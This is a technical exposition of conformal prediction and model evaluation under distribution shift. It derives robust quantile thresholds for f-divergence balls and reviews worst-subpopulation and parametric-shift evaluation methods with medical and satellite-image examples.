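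The proof depends on being able to choose any subgroup. If every patient's description is unique, a list of descriptions can pick out any set of patients in a finite population, including the tenth with the most extreme outcomes. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every subgroup defined by inputs must therefore guarantee it for groups defined by outcomes too. Covering 95% of that most extreme tenth requires very wide ranges.

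Both results depend on allowing all distributions and, in the second case, all subgroups. Restricting the list of groups avoids the problem, and assumptions about P can too. For instance, if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, some methods approach input-conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. Current research, such as *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), therefore aims for approximate or asymptotic versions of conditional coverage.

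### Robust validity

All the guarantees so far assume that the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients. This assumption can be easy to overlook when a guarantee is called "distribution-free". The term means that the shared distribution P can be anything, not that it can change. A new mix of patients can therefore lower coverage without contradicting any distribution-free theorem.

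Robust validity drops that assumption. It is the condition that a certified threshold has to meet, and Cauchois and colleagues write it as

Q( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1−α for every Q in a stated family

Robust validity requires one threshold that gives at least 95% coverage under every Q in the family, because the analyst has to fix the threshold before knowing which Q will occur. This is stronger than requiring a threshold for each Q separately, which is possible for any family because each Q has its own 95% quantile. If the clinic needs a threshold of 3 for its summer patients and 5 for its winter patients, the robust threshold for both seasons is 5, and the summer ranges are wider than summer alone would require.

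The threshold also depends on the calibration set, which is a random sample. Suppose half of all calibration sets give a low threshold and half give a high one, and two future distributions are possible.

| | Coverage under Q₁ | Coverage under Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 80% | 88% |
| High threshold | 100% | 92% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |

For each future distribution, average coverage is 90%. But suppose the data come from fraudsters who learn the threshold before choosing their behaviour. They will choose Q₁ when the threshold is low, giving 80% coverage, and Q₂ when it is high, giving 92%, so average coverage will be (80% + 92%)/2 = 86%. A guarantee that holds on average for each fixed Q therefore does not, by itself, protect against a Q that depends on the calibration set.

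Cauchois and colleagues state their main theorem for a future distribution that is fixed while the calibration set varies. They also give a lower bound on coverage for the particular calibration set drawn, but it depends on how the threshold compares with the true score distribution, which the analyst does not know. Long and colleagues allow the future distribution to depend on the calibration set. Their family contains the distributions obtained by moving the observed calibration scores by at most a set amount, and their threshold covers all of these for every calibration set. However, even without a shift, they can guarantee only with probability 1−β that the family contains the true future distribution.

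### What robust validity does not promise

Robust validity is still an average over cases. It holds under each Q as a whole, and says nothing directly about a single patient. It does protect a subgroup if the family contains the distribution in which only that subgroup remains, and with the chi-square divergence we can work out when it does. Restricting the population to a subgroup with share p multiplies the probability of its members by 1/p and reduces everyone else's to zero. The divergence is

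p · ½(1/p − 1)² + (1−p) · ½ = (1−p)/(2p)

The divergence is 0.125 for a subgroup of 80%, which is the radius used as an example earlier, and 4.5 for a subgroup of 10%. An analyst who chooses a radius of 4.5 therefore promises coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, which Barber and colleagues showed requires very large prediction sets. As p approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, so no finite radius yields coverage at every input.

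Robust validity, like ordinary validity, does not imply that the model is accurate. A model that predicts a price of zero for every house can still have a robustly valid interval.

Calibration is another separate property. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be correct. Prediction sets depend only on how the scores rank. If we multiply every score by ten, the threshold also rises tenfold and every set stays the same, but probabilities computed from the new scores would be quite different. An overconfident classifier can therefore produce valid sets. The 90% is also a property of the procedure and not of any one set, so a user should not conclude that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label.

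In other parts of statistics and machine learning, "robust" often means resistant to outliers or to tampering with the training data. Robust validation does not provide this resistance, but it can account for the damage when the calibration data are clean. A model trained on corrupted data may be poor, but its large errors on clean calibration data will make the prediction sets larger. Corrupted calibration data are more serious because they change the scores from which the analyst computes the threshold. Tampering may also make the model fail only when a certain mark appears in a photograph, and calibration on photographs without the mark will not detect this flaw. A future distribution in which the mark appears then lies outside any chi-square ball around the clean distribution.

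### Two sets that pass the test

The set of all possible labels satisfies every definition in this section. It always contains the true label, whatever the calibration set, group, input or future distribution, but it gives the user no information about which label is correct.

Requiring coverage close to the target, instead of far above it, excludes the trivial set but not a small variation on it. Split conformal prediction meets this requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, its marginal coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). But so does a procedure that ignores the input and returns all labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% at every input and under every distribution, yet its sets are useless. Only their size shows this, since they contain an average of 900 labels out of 1,000. Vovk therefore lists two goals for a prediction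 set, validity and efficiency, where efficiency means that the sets are as small as possible.

The second case comes from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026), which trains another model to predict where the original will fail. In its hypothetical population, 90% of cases appeared in the training data, as might happen at a company that mostly serves returning customers. A model that has memorised those cases and learned nothing general can reach 90% marginal coverage while being wrong about every case it hasn't seen.

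Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the model gives probability 1 to the right label for returning customers and to a wrong label for newcomers. With the negative log-probability as the score, true labels score zero for returning customers and infinity for newcomers. The 90% quantile is zero, so every set contains one label. Coverage is 90% and the average set size is 1. Both figures look excellent, but neither figure is enough to tell that the model fails every newcomer.

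If we now require 90% coverage under any shift that at most doubles the weight of any cases, the memorising model's sets can miss at most 5% of today's cases, so they must cover at least half of the newcomers. This requires an infinite threshold, which turns every set, including those for returning customers, into the trivial set of all 1,000 labels.

A model would do better if it reflected its uncertainty about newcomers by spreading its probability evenly over the 1,000 labels. Their true labels would then score ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With that score as the threshold, returning customers would still get one label and newcomers would get all 1,000, for an average set size of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9.

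Both models have robustly valid sets, with at least 90% coverage under the assumed shifts, so validity alone doesn't distinguish them. A report of validity should therefore include set size, measured at the threshold that the stated family of shifts requires. Sizes for separate groups are better still, because readers can't tell from an average of 100.9 labels that nine customers in ten receive a single, correct label.

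## Computing a threshold that holds for every nearby distribution

An f-divergence ball contains infinitely many distributions, and a robust threshold has to reach the target coverage under all of them. Cauchois and colleagues reduce finding this threshold to a calculation with one unknown. Their method keeps the split conformal procedure but takes a higher quantile of the calibration scores. The level of that quantile depends on the target coverage, the choice of f and the radius ρ, but not on the model or the data.

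The easiest way to derive the level is to fix a threshold, work out how far a shift can lower its coverage, and then solve for the threshold whose lowest coverage equals the target.

### From a shifted distribution to two outcomes

For a fixed threshold t, an example is a hit if the score of its true label is at most t, and a miss otherwise. The coverage β is the probability of a hit under P, the distribution of the calibration data, and z is the coverage under a new distribution Q. We want the smallest z over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

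Q can reweight examples in any pattern, but raising the probability of some misses more than others increases the divergence without lowering coverage any further. Suppose 10% of cases are misses, and Q triples the probability of half of them, leaves the other half unchanged and scales down all the hits by the same factor so that the total stays at 1. Misses then make up 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 20% of cases, and the chi-square divergence is about 0.106. Doubling the probability of every miss also gives 20%, but with a divergence of only about 0.056.

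*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives a short proof that this always works. The proof replaces each example's ratio of new to old probability with the average ratio over its group, either the hits or the misses. This leaves the probability of a hit unchanged. It cannot increase the divergence, because f is convex and so its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). The worst Q can therefore be taken to multiply the probability of every hit by z/β and that of every miss by (1−z)/(1−β).

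The distribution of scores never shifts more than the distribution of examples. We can prove this result, called the data processing inequality, by averaging over examples with the same score instead of over hits and misses.

The reduction can be substantial. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the shift from an 80/20 mix to a 60/40 mix had a divergence of 0.125. It raised the share of misses from 10% to 15%, and the divergence between those two distributions of hits and misses is only 0.014. Photographs from a new camera may contain pixel patterns that have zero probability under P, which makes the chi-square divergence between the two distributions of photographs infinite, yet the scores may hardly change. The guarantee requires a limit only on the divergence between the score distributions.

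### The lowest coverage of a fixed threshold

With only two outcomes left, the lowest coverage is

g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 such that β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ

For the chi-square function f(t) = ½(t−1)², the two terms on the left are (z−β)²/(2β) and (z−β)²/(2(1−β)). They add up to (z−β)²/(2β(1−β)), so the constraint says that z lies within √(2ρβ(1−β)) of β, and

g(β) = max( 0, β − √(2ρβ(1−β)) )

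For an ordinary 90% threshold and ρ = 0.125, this gives 0.9 − √(0.25 × 0.09) = 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The change in the mix of A and B had the same divergence but lowered coverage only to 85%.

If ρ is large enough, g(β) is zero. For an ordinary 90% threshold, this happens at ρ = 4.5, because the ball then includes the distribution made up entirely of the examples that the threshold misses today.

In the original paper, Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-square divergence with f(t) = ½(t−1)² but print the formula for g beside f(t) = (t−1)². The 2 under the square root in that formula is correct only if f includes the ½. Without the ½, the constraint becomes (z−β)²/(β(1−β)) ≤ ρ and the square root becomes √(ρβ(1−β)). Aigner-Horev and colleagues, who include the ½, find that an event's probability can grow from p to at most p + √(2ρp(1−p)). Setting p = 1−β, the probability of a miss, gives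 the same formula for g.

The slip matters to anyone who combines a radius from one convention with a formula from the other. If the radius is 0.05 in the convention with the ½ and the target coverage is 90%, using √(ρβ(1−β)) by mistake gives a threshold whose coverage can fall to 88.0%. The opposite mistake is safe but makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. Cauchois and colleagues also write f(t) = (t−1)² when they describe their experiments, so a radius of 0.01 there may correspond to 0.005 in the convention used here.

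### The robust threshold

A threshold t is good enough if its lowest coverage is at least the target. Writing F(t) for the share of scores at or below t under P, the condition is

g(F(t)) ≥ 1−α

The function g never decreases as β grows, and it rises strictly once it is above zero. The condition is therefore the same as F(t) ≥ g⁻¹(1−α), where g⁻¹(1−α) is the largest β for which g(β) is at most 1−α. The smallest t that satisfies this is, by definition, the quantile of P at level g⁻¹(1−α). Cauchois and colleagues state the result as

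worst-case quantile at level 1−α = ordinary quantile of P at level g⁻¹(1−α)

For the chi-square divergence, solving a quadratic equation gives the level directly. With τ = 1−α,

g⁻¹(τ) = ( τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1−τ)) ) / (1 + 2ρ)

The table gives the levels for 90% coverage. Its last column shows how much more common misses become under the worst permitted shift, which raises the miss rate to exactly 10%.

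| Radius ρ | Quantile level | Misses before the shift | Growth of misses in the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | none |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 1.5 times |
| 0.05 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 2.6 times |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 3.7 times |

As the last column shows, the threshold for a radius of 0.05 still works if the hardest 3.9% of today's cases become 2.6 times as common. The level rises fastest when the radius is small. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 adds 3.5 percentage points, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only 3.8.

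Other divergences may have no such formula, but a binary search finds the level quickly. For any β above the target, lowering coverage from β to 1−α requires a divergence of

β f((1−α)/β) + (1−β) f(α/(1−β))

and this grows with β. The search looks for the largest β at which it is still within ρ. Take the chi-square divergence again, with ρ = 0.05 and a target of 90%. The answer lies between 0.9 and 1. At the midpoint, 0.95, the divergence is 0.026, so β can go higher. At 0.975 it is 0.115, which is too much, and at 0.9625 it is 0.054, still slightly too much. After ten such steps, the remaining interval is about 0.0001 wide, and it contains 0.9611.

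The levels in the table apply to every model and every score, but the increase in the threshold depends on the scores. If a regression model's errors are normally distributed, moving from the 90% to the 96.1% quantile of the absolute error widens the intervals by about 26%. If the absolute errors are exponentially distributed, so that large errors are more common, the same move widens them by 41%.

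The threshold is cautious because the method does not specify the kind of shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that the method guards against the worst joint shift in inputs and labels, without distinguishing covariate shift from a change in the relation between them. An analyst who knows only that the divergence is at most 0.125 has to use the 97.6% quantile, whereas one who knows that only the mix of A and B will change, and by how much, can choose a threshold with 90% coverage under the new mix.

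### High coverage targets

Engineers use the same idea to design systems that may exceed a limit, such as a maximum temperature, only with a small probability called the risk level. A review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), credits Jiang and Guan, among others, with showing that meeting this requirement for every distribution in an f-divergence ball is equivalent to meeting it for the distribution at the ball's center with a lower risk level. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) says the robust problem is almost no harder to solve than the ordinary one, apart from computing the new level. In prediction, the risk level is α and the adjusted level is 1 − g⁻¹(1−α), the share of misses before the shift.

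That share shrinks much faster than α. At ρ = 0.1, a 90% target allows misses in 2.7% of today's cases, a 95% target in 0.86%, and a 99% target in only 0.046%, or about one case in 2,200. The share shrinks this fast because a small divergence is enough to multiply the probability of a rare event. Doubling the share of misses from 1% to 2% takes a chi-square divergence of about 0.005, while doubling it from 10% to 20% takes about 0.056.

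In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) show how severe this becomes in control engineering, where a risk level of 1% is typical. They took 25 normal distributions with different means and spreads and, for each of several measures, found the smallest ambiguity set that contained them all. Keeping the risk at 1% throughout the set meant that the risk under the central distribution could be at most about 0.03% with a chi-square measure, and had to be zero with total variation, which is half the total absolute difference between two distributions. With a limit on how much the weight of any case can grow, like the one in the house-price example, it could be 0.49%, because this limit divides the risk level by a constant, here about 2.05. The limit on weights did better at every risk level below 40%. For a 99% target, f-divergence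 balls may therefore be a poor choice, even though the calculation is just as easy.

### When the shift is larger than assumed

The function g also gives the coverage that remains if the analyst underestimates the shift. Write g_ρ for the function at radius ρ, and let ρ* be the divergence of the shift that in fact occurs. A threshold computed for radius ρ has coverage g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) before the shift, so its coverage afterwards is at least

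g_ρ*( g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) )

Suppose the analyst assumes ρ = 0.01 but the actual shift has ρ* = 0.05. The threshold computed for ρ = 0.01 has 93.5% coverage before the shift. The worst shift with ρ* = 0.05 lowers coverage by √(0.1 × 0.935 × 0.065), or 7.8 percentage points, to 85.7%. The same size of shift could lower the coverage of an ordinary 90% threshold to 80.5%, so assuming ρ = 0.01 still prevents more than half of the possible shortfall below 90%.

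The next table gives the lowest coverage for a 90% target under several combinations of assumed and actual shift, for an analyst who knows P exactly.

| Assumed radius ρ | ρ* = 0 | ρ* = 0.01 | ρ* = 0.05 | ρ* = 0.1 | ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 76.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.05 | 96.1% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 81.0% |

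Cauchois and colleagues describe this behaviour as "graceful degradation", which is fair for small errors in the radius. If the radius is set to 0.05 and the actual shift is 0.1, coverage is still at least 87.5%. But in the last column, even the most cautious of these thresholds can miss nearly a fifth of cases, almost twice the target rate. These figures are worst cases, and a shift of size 0.5 that mainly affects the hits may leave coverage unchanged or raise it.

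The first column shows coverage when no shift occurs. An analyst who assumed ρ = 0.1 and asked for 90% coverage gets 97.3%, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

### The guarantee with a finite calibration set

In practice the analyst does not know P and has only n calibration scores. The simplest approach is to treat these scores as if they were the whole distribution and take their quantile at level g_ρ⁻¹(1−α). That quantile is the k-th smallest score, where k is n·g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) rounded up. Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues says that the resulting prediction sets satisfy

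P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ g_ρ*( k/(n+1) )

for a new example drawn independently of the calibration set, from a distribution at any finite divergence ρ*. The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new examples.

The proof starts with a fixed calibration set, so the threshold is a constant. If its coverage under P is B, its coverage under the new distribution is at least g_ρ*(B), by the definition of g. B varies from one calibration set to another, but g is convex, so the average of g_ρ*(B) over calibration sets is at least g_ρ* of the average of B. The average of B is the probability that a new example from P scores at or below the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, which is at least k/(n+1) by the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. Since g never decreases, the average coverage under the new distribution is at least g_ρ*(k/(n+1)), which proves the theorem.

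With n = 1,000, a 90% target and ρ = 0.05, the level is 0.9611 and k is 962. If the shift is no larger than assumed, coverage is at least g(962/1001) = 89.98%. If the assumed radius is 0.01 but the actual shift is 0.05, k is 935 and the bound is 85.6%, close to the 85.7% in the table. With 1,000 scores, an error in the radius therefore affects the bound far more than the finite sample size does.

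The small shortfall below 90% has the same cause as in split conformal prediction without the "+1": the analyst has not counted the new example. Corollary 2.1 limits the shortfall. If ρ* ≤ ρ, then

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − c/(n+1)

where c is g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) multiplied by the slope of g_ρ at that point. This follows from convexity, because the graph of g_ρ lies above its tangent line. For a 90% target, c is about 1.2 at ρ = 0.01, 1.7 at ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 at ρ = 0.1, so with 1,000 scores the shortfall is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The slope is greater for larger radii because the worst shift also magnifies errors in estimating the quantile.

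Corollary 2.2 removes the shortfall. Cauchois and colleagues replace α with a slightly smaller number,

α_n = 1 − g_ρ( (1 + 1/n) · g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) )

and compute the worst-case quantile at level 1−α_n. The formula looks complicated, but applying g_ρ⁻¹ undoes g_ρ and leaves an ordinary quantile at level (1 + 1/n)·g_ρ⁻¹(1−α). In terms of the sorted scores, k is now (n+1)·g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) rounded up. This is the split conformal rule with g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) in place of 1−α, and it guarantees coverage of at least 1−α whenever ρ* ≤ ρ.

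With 1,000 scores, the correction moves the threshold up by one place:

| Radius ρ | Uncorrected score | Coverage at least | Corrected score | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900th | 89.91% | 901st | 90.01% |
| 0.01 | 935th | 89.90% | 936th | 90.02% |
| 0.05 | 962nd | 89.98% | 963rd | 90.16% |
| 0.1 | 973rd | 89.83% | 974th | 90.06% |

The complete procedure differs from split conformal prediction only in the second and fourth steps:

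1. Fix the model and the score using the training data, and choose α, the function f and the radius ρ.
2. Compute the level g_ρ⁻¹(1−α), by formula or binary search.
3. Compute and sort the n calibration scores.
4. Take as threshold the k-th smallest, where k is (n+1)·g_ρ⁻¹(1−α) rounded up. If k is greater than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For each new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

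*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) restates the corrected rule for planning a vehicle's path among others whose behaviour may change. Each example is a whole traffic scene, and its score is the largest scaled error in predicting any other vehicle's position at any time, so one threshold covers all the vehicles and times together.

The fourth step determines how much calibration data the method needs. A finite threshold for 90% coverage requires 9 scores without a shift, 15 at ρ = 0.01, 25 at ρ = 0.05 and 36 at ρ = 0.1. The requirement grows quickly with the coverage target. At ρ = 0.1, 99% coverage requires 2,194 scores, compared with 99 for ordinary split conformal prediction.

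### A guarantee for one calibration set

The guarantees in Theorem 1 and its corollaries hold on average over calibration sets, so they don't protect against an unlucky set or against the fraudsters who learn the threshold before they act. A higher threshold protects against both.

The first step of the proof holds for each calibration set separately. If the threshold's coverage under P is at least g_ρ⁻¹(1−α), its coverage is at least 1−α under every distribution in the ball, including one that someone picks after seeing the threshold. The analyst therefore only has to ensure, with high probability, that coverage under P is at least g_ρ⁻¹(1−α). This problem involves no distribution shift, and the exact binomial method for calibration-conditional coverage solves it.

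For 1,000 scores, ρ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this method uses the 972nd smallest score as the threshold, whereas the corrected rule uses the 963rd. The 972nd score gives at least 90% coverage under every permitted shift for at least 95% of the calibration sets that could have been drawn.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration examples must be independent draws from a single distribution P. Cauchois and colleagues mention only exchangeability in their abstract, but their theorems assume independent scores. Ten photographs of the same street or ten measurements of one patient therefore count as fewer than ten independent examples. The new example must also be independent of the calibration set, but it may come from a different distribution.

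The analyst must fix the score before looking at the calibration data. If the analyst tries several scores and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on those data, the score depends on the data and the ranking argument no longer applies.

Cauchois and colleagues also require f to grow faster than any straight line. This ensures that g reaches 1 when β does, so a high enough quantile always meets the target. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler functions meet this condition, but total variation, with f(t) = ½|t−1|, does not. For a total variation radius r, Rahaman and colleagues give g(β) = max(0, β−r), which raises the required quantile level from 1−α to 1−α+r. With r = 0.05, a 90% target needs the 95% quantile, and with r above 0.1, no quantile is high enough for that target. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves a separate guarantee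 that includes total variation.

The remaining assumption is that ρ* ≤ ρ. Since g_ρ(β) falls as ρ grows, this assumption makes the bound for the actual shift at least as good as the bound for the assumed one. (Cauchois and colleagues reverse the inequality between these bounds in their proof of the corollaries, but the lemma they cite states it correctly.) The analyst cannot confirm the assumption from the calibration scores, because they all come from P and ρ* depends on a distribution the analyst has not yet seen.

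## Certifying the average loss of a fixed model

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic model may want to know how often the model would be wrong if patients or medical practice changed. Prediction sets do not answer that question. The hospital needs an upper bound on the model's expected loss over a family of shifts:

sup over Q of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ]

This is the inner maximisation of DRO training, with θ fixed at its trained values. Without the outer minimisation, the problem is much easier. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, note that one method of training against the worst subpopulation solves an optimisation problem with n² variables at every step, where n is the number of training examples. Evaluating a finished model avoids solving that problem, so it remains possible for models too large to train robustly.

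### The worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share p of the data. Let W stand for the attributes that can define a subpopulation, such as age and income, and m(W) for the model's average loss on cases with attributes W. The worst average loss is

R_p = min over η of { η + (1/p) · E_P[ (m(W) − η)₊ ] }

where (a)₊ equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

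The formula works because restricting the data to a share p multiplies the weight of any case by at most 1/p. For any number η, the average loss in the subpopulation is η plus the average of m(W) − η. Setting the negative values of m(W) − η to zero can only raise that average, and the resulting average is at most 1/p times its value over the full data. Every η therefore gives an upper bound. The lowest bound comes from the η that m(W) exceeds in a share p of cases, and it equals the average loss over those worst cases.

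For model A, which misprices 90% of houses by 1 and 10% by 6, the worst half has p = 0.5 and η = 1. The formula gives 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.0, the worst-case mean found earlier. Choosing η = 2 would give 2.8, a valid but loose upper bound.

This calculation assumes that the subpopulation can be chosen by the size of each house's error, but W usually contains less information than that. Suppose W records only which of two equally large districts a house is in, and the large errors affect 12% of houses in the first district and 8% in the second. The worst half is then the first district, with a mean error of 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 6 = 1.6.

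The analyst also has to choose p. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a group that the model ought to serve well. Alternatively, they suggest setting the highest acceptable loss and reporting the smallest p for which R_p stays within it, which they call a "certificate of robustness". For model A, R_p is 1 + 0.5/p when p is at least 0.1, so if the mean error must not exceed 3, the smallest p is 25%.

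### Estimating the worst loss from data

The analyst observes individual losses but not m(W), and when W includes many attributes, every case might have a different W. Li and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to fit a regression that predicts the loss from W, and apply the formula to the rest. They then swap the parts and average the results.

A regression tends to average out high losses that occur in small groups of cases, so the estimate includes a correction. The correction is the average of actual minus predicted loss among the cases that the regression ranks in the worst share p. The corrected estimate is essentially the average actual loss of those cases. If the regression ranks cases badly, this group has a lower average loss than the true worst group, and the estimate tends to be too low.

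Li and colleagues prove that this error becomes negligible in large samples if the regression improves quickly enough with more data, and they use this result to derive confidence intervals. They also give bounds for finite samples, but these contain quantities the analyst does not know. The resulting certificate is weaker than the coverage guarantee of robust validation, which does not depend on how well a regression performs.

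They tried the method on two problems. The first was predicting the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as three other methods, two of them much more flexible, even on the worst 5% of patients. They chose 5% because it was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. But all four models had losses up to six times the average on that worst 5%.

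The second problem was to identify land use in satellite images. Four neural networks had accuracies between 59% and 61% on held-out images from the same period as their training data. On those images, a network trained with a penalty meant to make it stable across settings had the lowest average loss. A network based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the lowest worst-subpopulation loss, with the images' metadata as W. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network had a slightly lower average loss than the network trained with the penalty (2.84 against 2.94) and a much lower loss in Africa, the hardest region (3.08 against 4.46).

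This evidence is encouraging but modest. It covers four models and one dataset, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based network because earlier work had already found such models robust.

### Holding part of the distribution fixed

A worst subpopulation can differ from the original data in ways unrelated to the change the analyst has in mind. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) give the example of hospital doctors becoming more or less likely to order blood tests. The patients would stay the same, but an unrestricted search for the worst case might select a group with a different mix of ages.

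Their method divides the variables into three groups. The distribution of Z stays fixed, the distribution of W given Z may change, and the remaining variables V continue to depend on W and Z as before:

P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z)

Only the middle factor changes. The analyst looks for the worst subsample of share p, subject to the condition that it contains the same share p of the cases at each value of Z. If Z is age, for instance, the subsample has to keep the original age distribution. The formula for the worst loss becomes

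R_p = E_P[ η(Z) + (1/p) · (m(W,Z) − η(Z))₊ ]

where m(W,Z) is the average loss given W and Z, and η(Z) is the level that a share p of the cases with that Z exceed. With no fixed variables, this is the formula of Li and colleagues.

Estimation now takes two regressions, one for the average loss and one for η(Z), plus the same kind of correction. A small error in η has almost no effect on the result because the true η minimises the expression, and the correction cancels the main effect of small errors in the predicted loss. Li and colleagues therefore seem mistaken in objecting that estimating η separately leaves a bias that the correction does not remove, though they may be right that the published proof has gaps.

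Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to a hospital they call Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. W recorded which laboratory tests doctors had ordered, and Z contained demographics and whether the patient had sepsis.

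To check the estimates, they used Hospital B in the same network, where doctors ordered one of the tests for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of Hospital A's data. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample roughly matched its actual accuracy at Hospital B, which was lower than at Hospital A.

The match is less impressive than it looks because Subbaswamy and colleagues used Hospital B's ordering rate to pick the 39%, which they could not have done for an unknown hospital. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients at A and 97.2% at B, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from the difference in sepsis rates, which the analysis held fixed.

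The description of the worst subsamples may be the more useful result. As p shrank, the correlation between having sepsis and having a test ordered fell. The model is therefore most at risk in a hospital that tests patients widely instead of selectively, and a regulator could put that in a warning label. Doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in testing, did better on its own worst subsamples, and the difference was significant when p was 10% or less.

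Subsampling can change how often events appear in the data, but it cannot add events that the data lacks. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that emergency-department records cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

### The laboratory-testing example

The worst case can be absurd even when the patient population is fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated hospital where half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A classifier predicts disease from whether a doctor ordered a test and what the result was, and is right for 75% of patients.

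The worst 20% subsample, with the proportion of sick patients held fixed, must contain 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones. Since 27% of healthy patients had a test and 27% of sick patients did not, the subsample can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. A 20% share is therefore small enough to permit any testing policy, and the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The classifier treats a missing test as a sign of health, so it misclassifies every sick patient and its accuracy drops to 16%.

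Thams and colleagues instead describe a shift by explicit parameters. In their example, the log-odds of a patient being tested (the logarithm of the probability of testing divided by the probability of not testing) are −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones. The shift adds δ₀ to every patient's log-odds and a further δ₁ to those of sick patients. An analyst can then ask doctors whether the worst-case shift could happen, and tighten the limits on δ₀ and δ₁ if it could not.

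| Permitted change in testing | Testing in the worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% of healthy and 73% of sick patients | 75% |
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | All healthy patients, no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | 11% of healthy and 49% of sick patients | 69% |

The last row limits the fall in the overall testing rate to 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%.

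Worst-case accuracy rises from 16% to 69% down the table, although neither the model nor the data changed. Discarding policies is reasonable if doctors have good grounds for ruling them out. But a developer could use the same procedure to discard inconvenient shifts until the model passes, which would make the bound worth little. Thams and colleagues warn of false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes.

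The other methods can also be defended against the objection that their worst cases are implausible. Li and colleagues agree that families built from mathematical distances are often hard to interpret, and argue that non-specialists can understand "any group of at least 20%". They can also restrict W to a few attributes. Subbaswamy and colleagues rely mainly on the choice of which variables to hold fixed, but the example shows that this may not be enough. They can also report the testing rate in each worst subsample, as they did for sepsis, so reviewers can see where the shifts stop being credible. Thams and colleagues regard their method and subsampling as complementary.

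### Approximating the loss under a parametric shift

Finding the worst δ is difficult in general, because the loss may have many peaks and each estimate of it requires reweighting the data. If the weights become large, a few examples dominate the estimate. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original distribution by a quadratic function. When δ is a single number added to the log-odds of a yes-or-no variable W,

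E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + g·δ + ½·h·δ²

g is the average covariance between the loss and W among cases with the same Z, and h is the same average with W replaced by its squared deviation from its mean given Z. The analyst can estimate both from the original data without weights. With many parameters, g becomes a vector and h a matrix, and efficient algorithms can find the maximum over parameter values within a given distance of zero.

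In the laboratory example with δ₁ = 0, the approximate error rate is 25.2 − 2.4δ₀ + 3.7δ₀², in per cent. At δ₀ = −1.05 this formula gives an accuracy of 68.2%, close to the true 68.8%, but at δ₀ = −4 it gives 6%, when the true accuracy is 52%. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error, but computing it requires covariances under the shifted distributions. The method therefore estimates the worst loss but does not give a strict upper bound on it.

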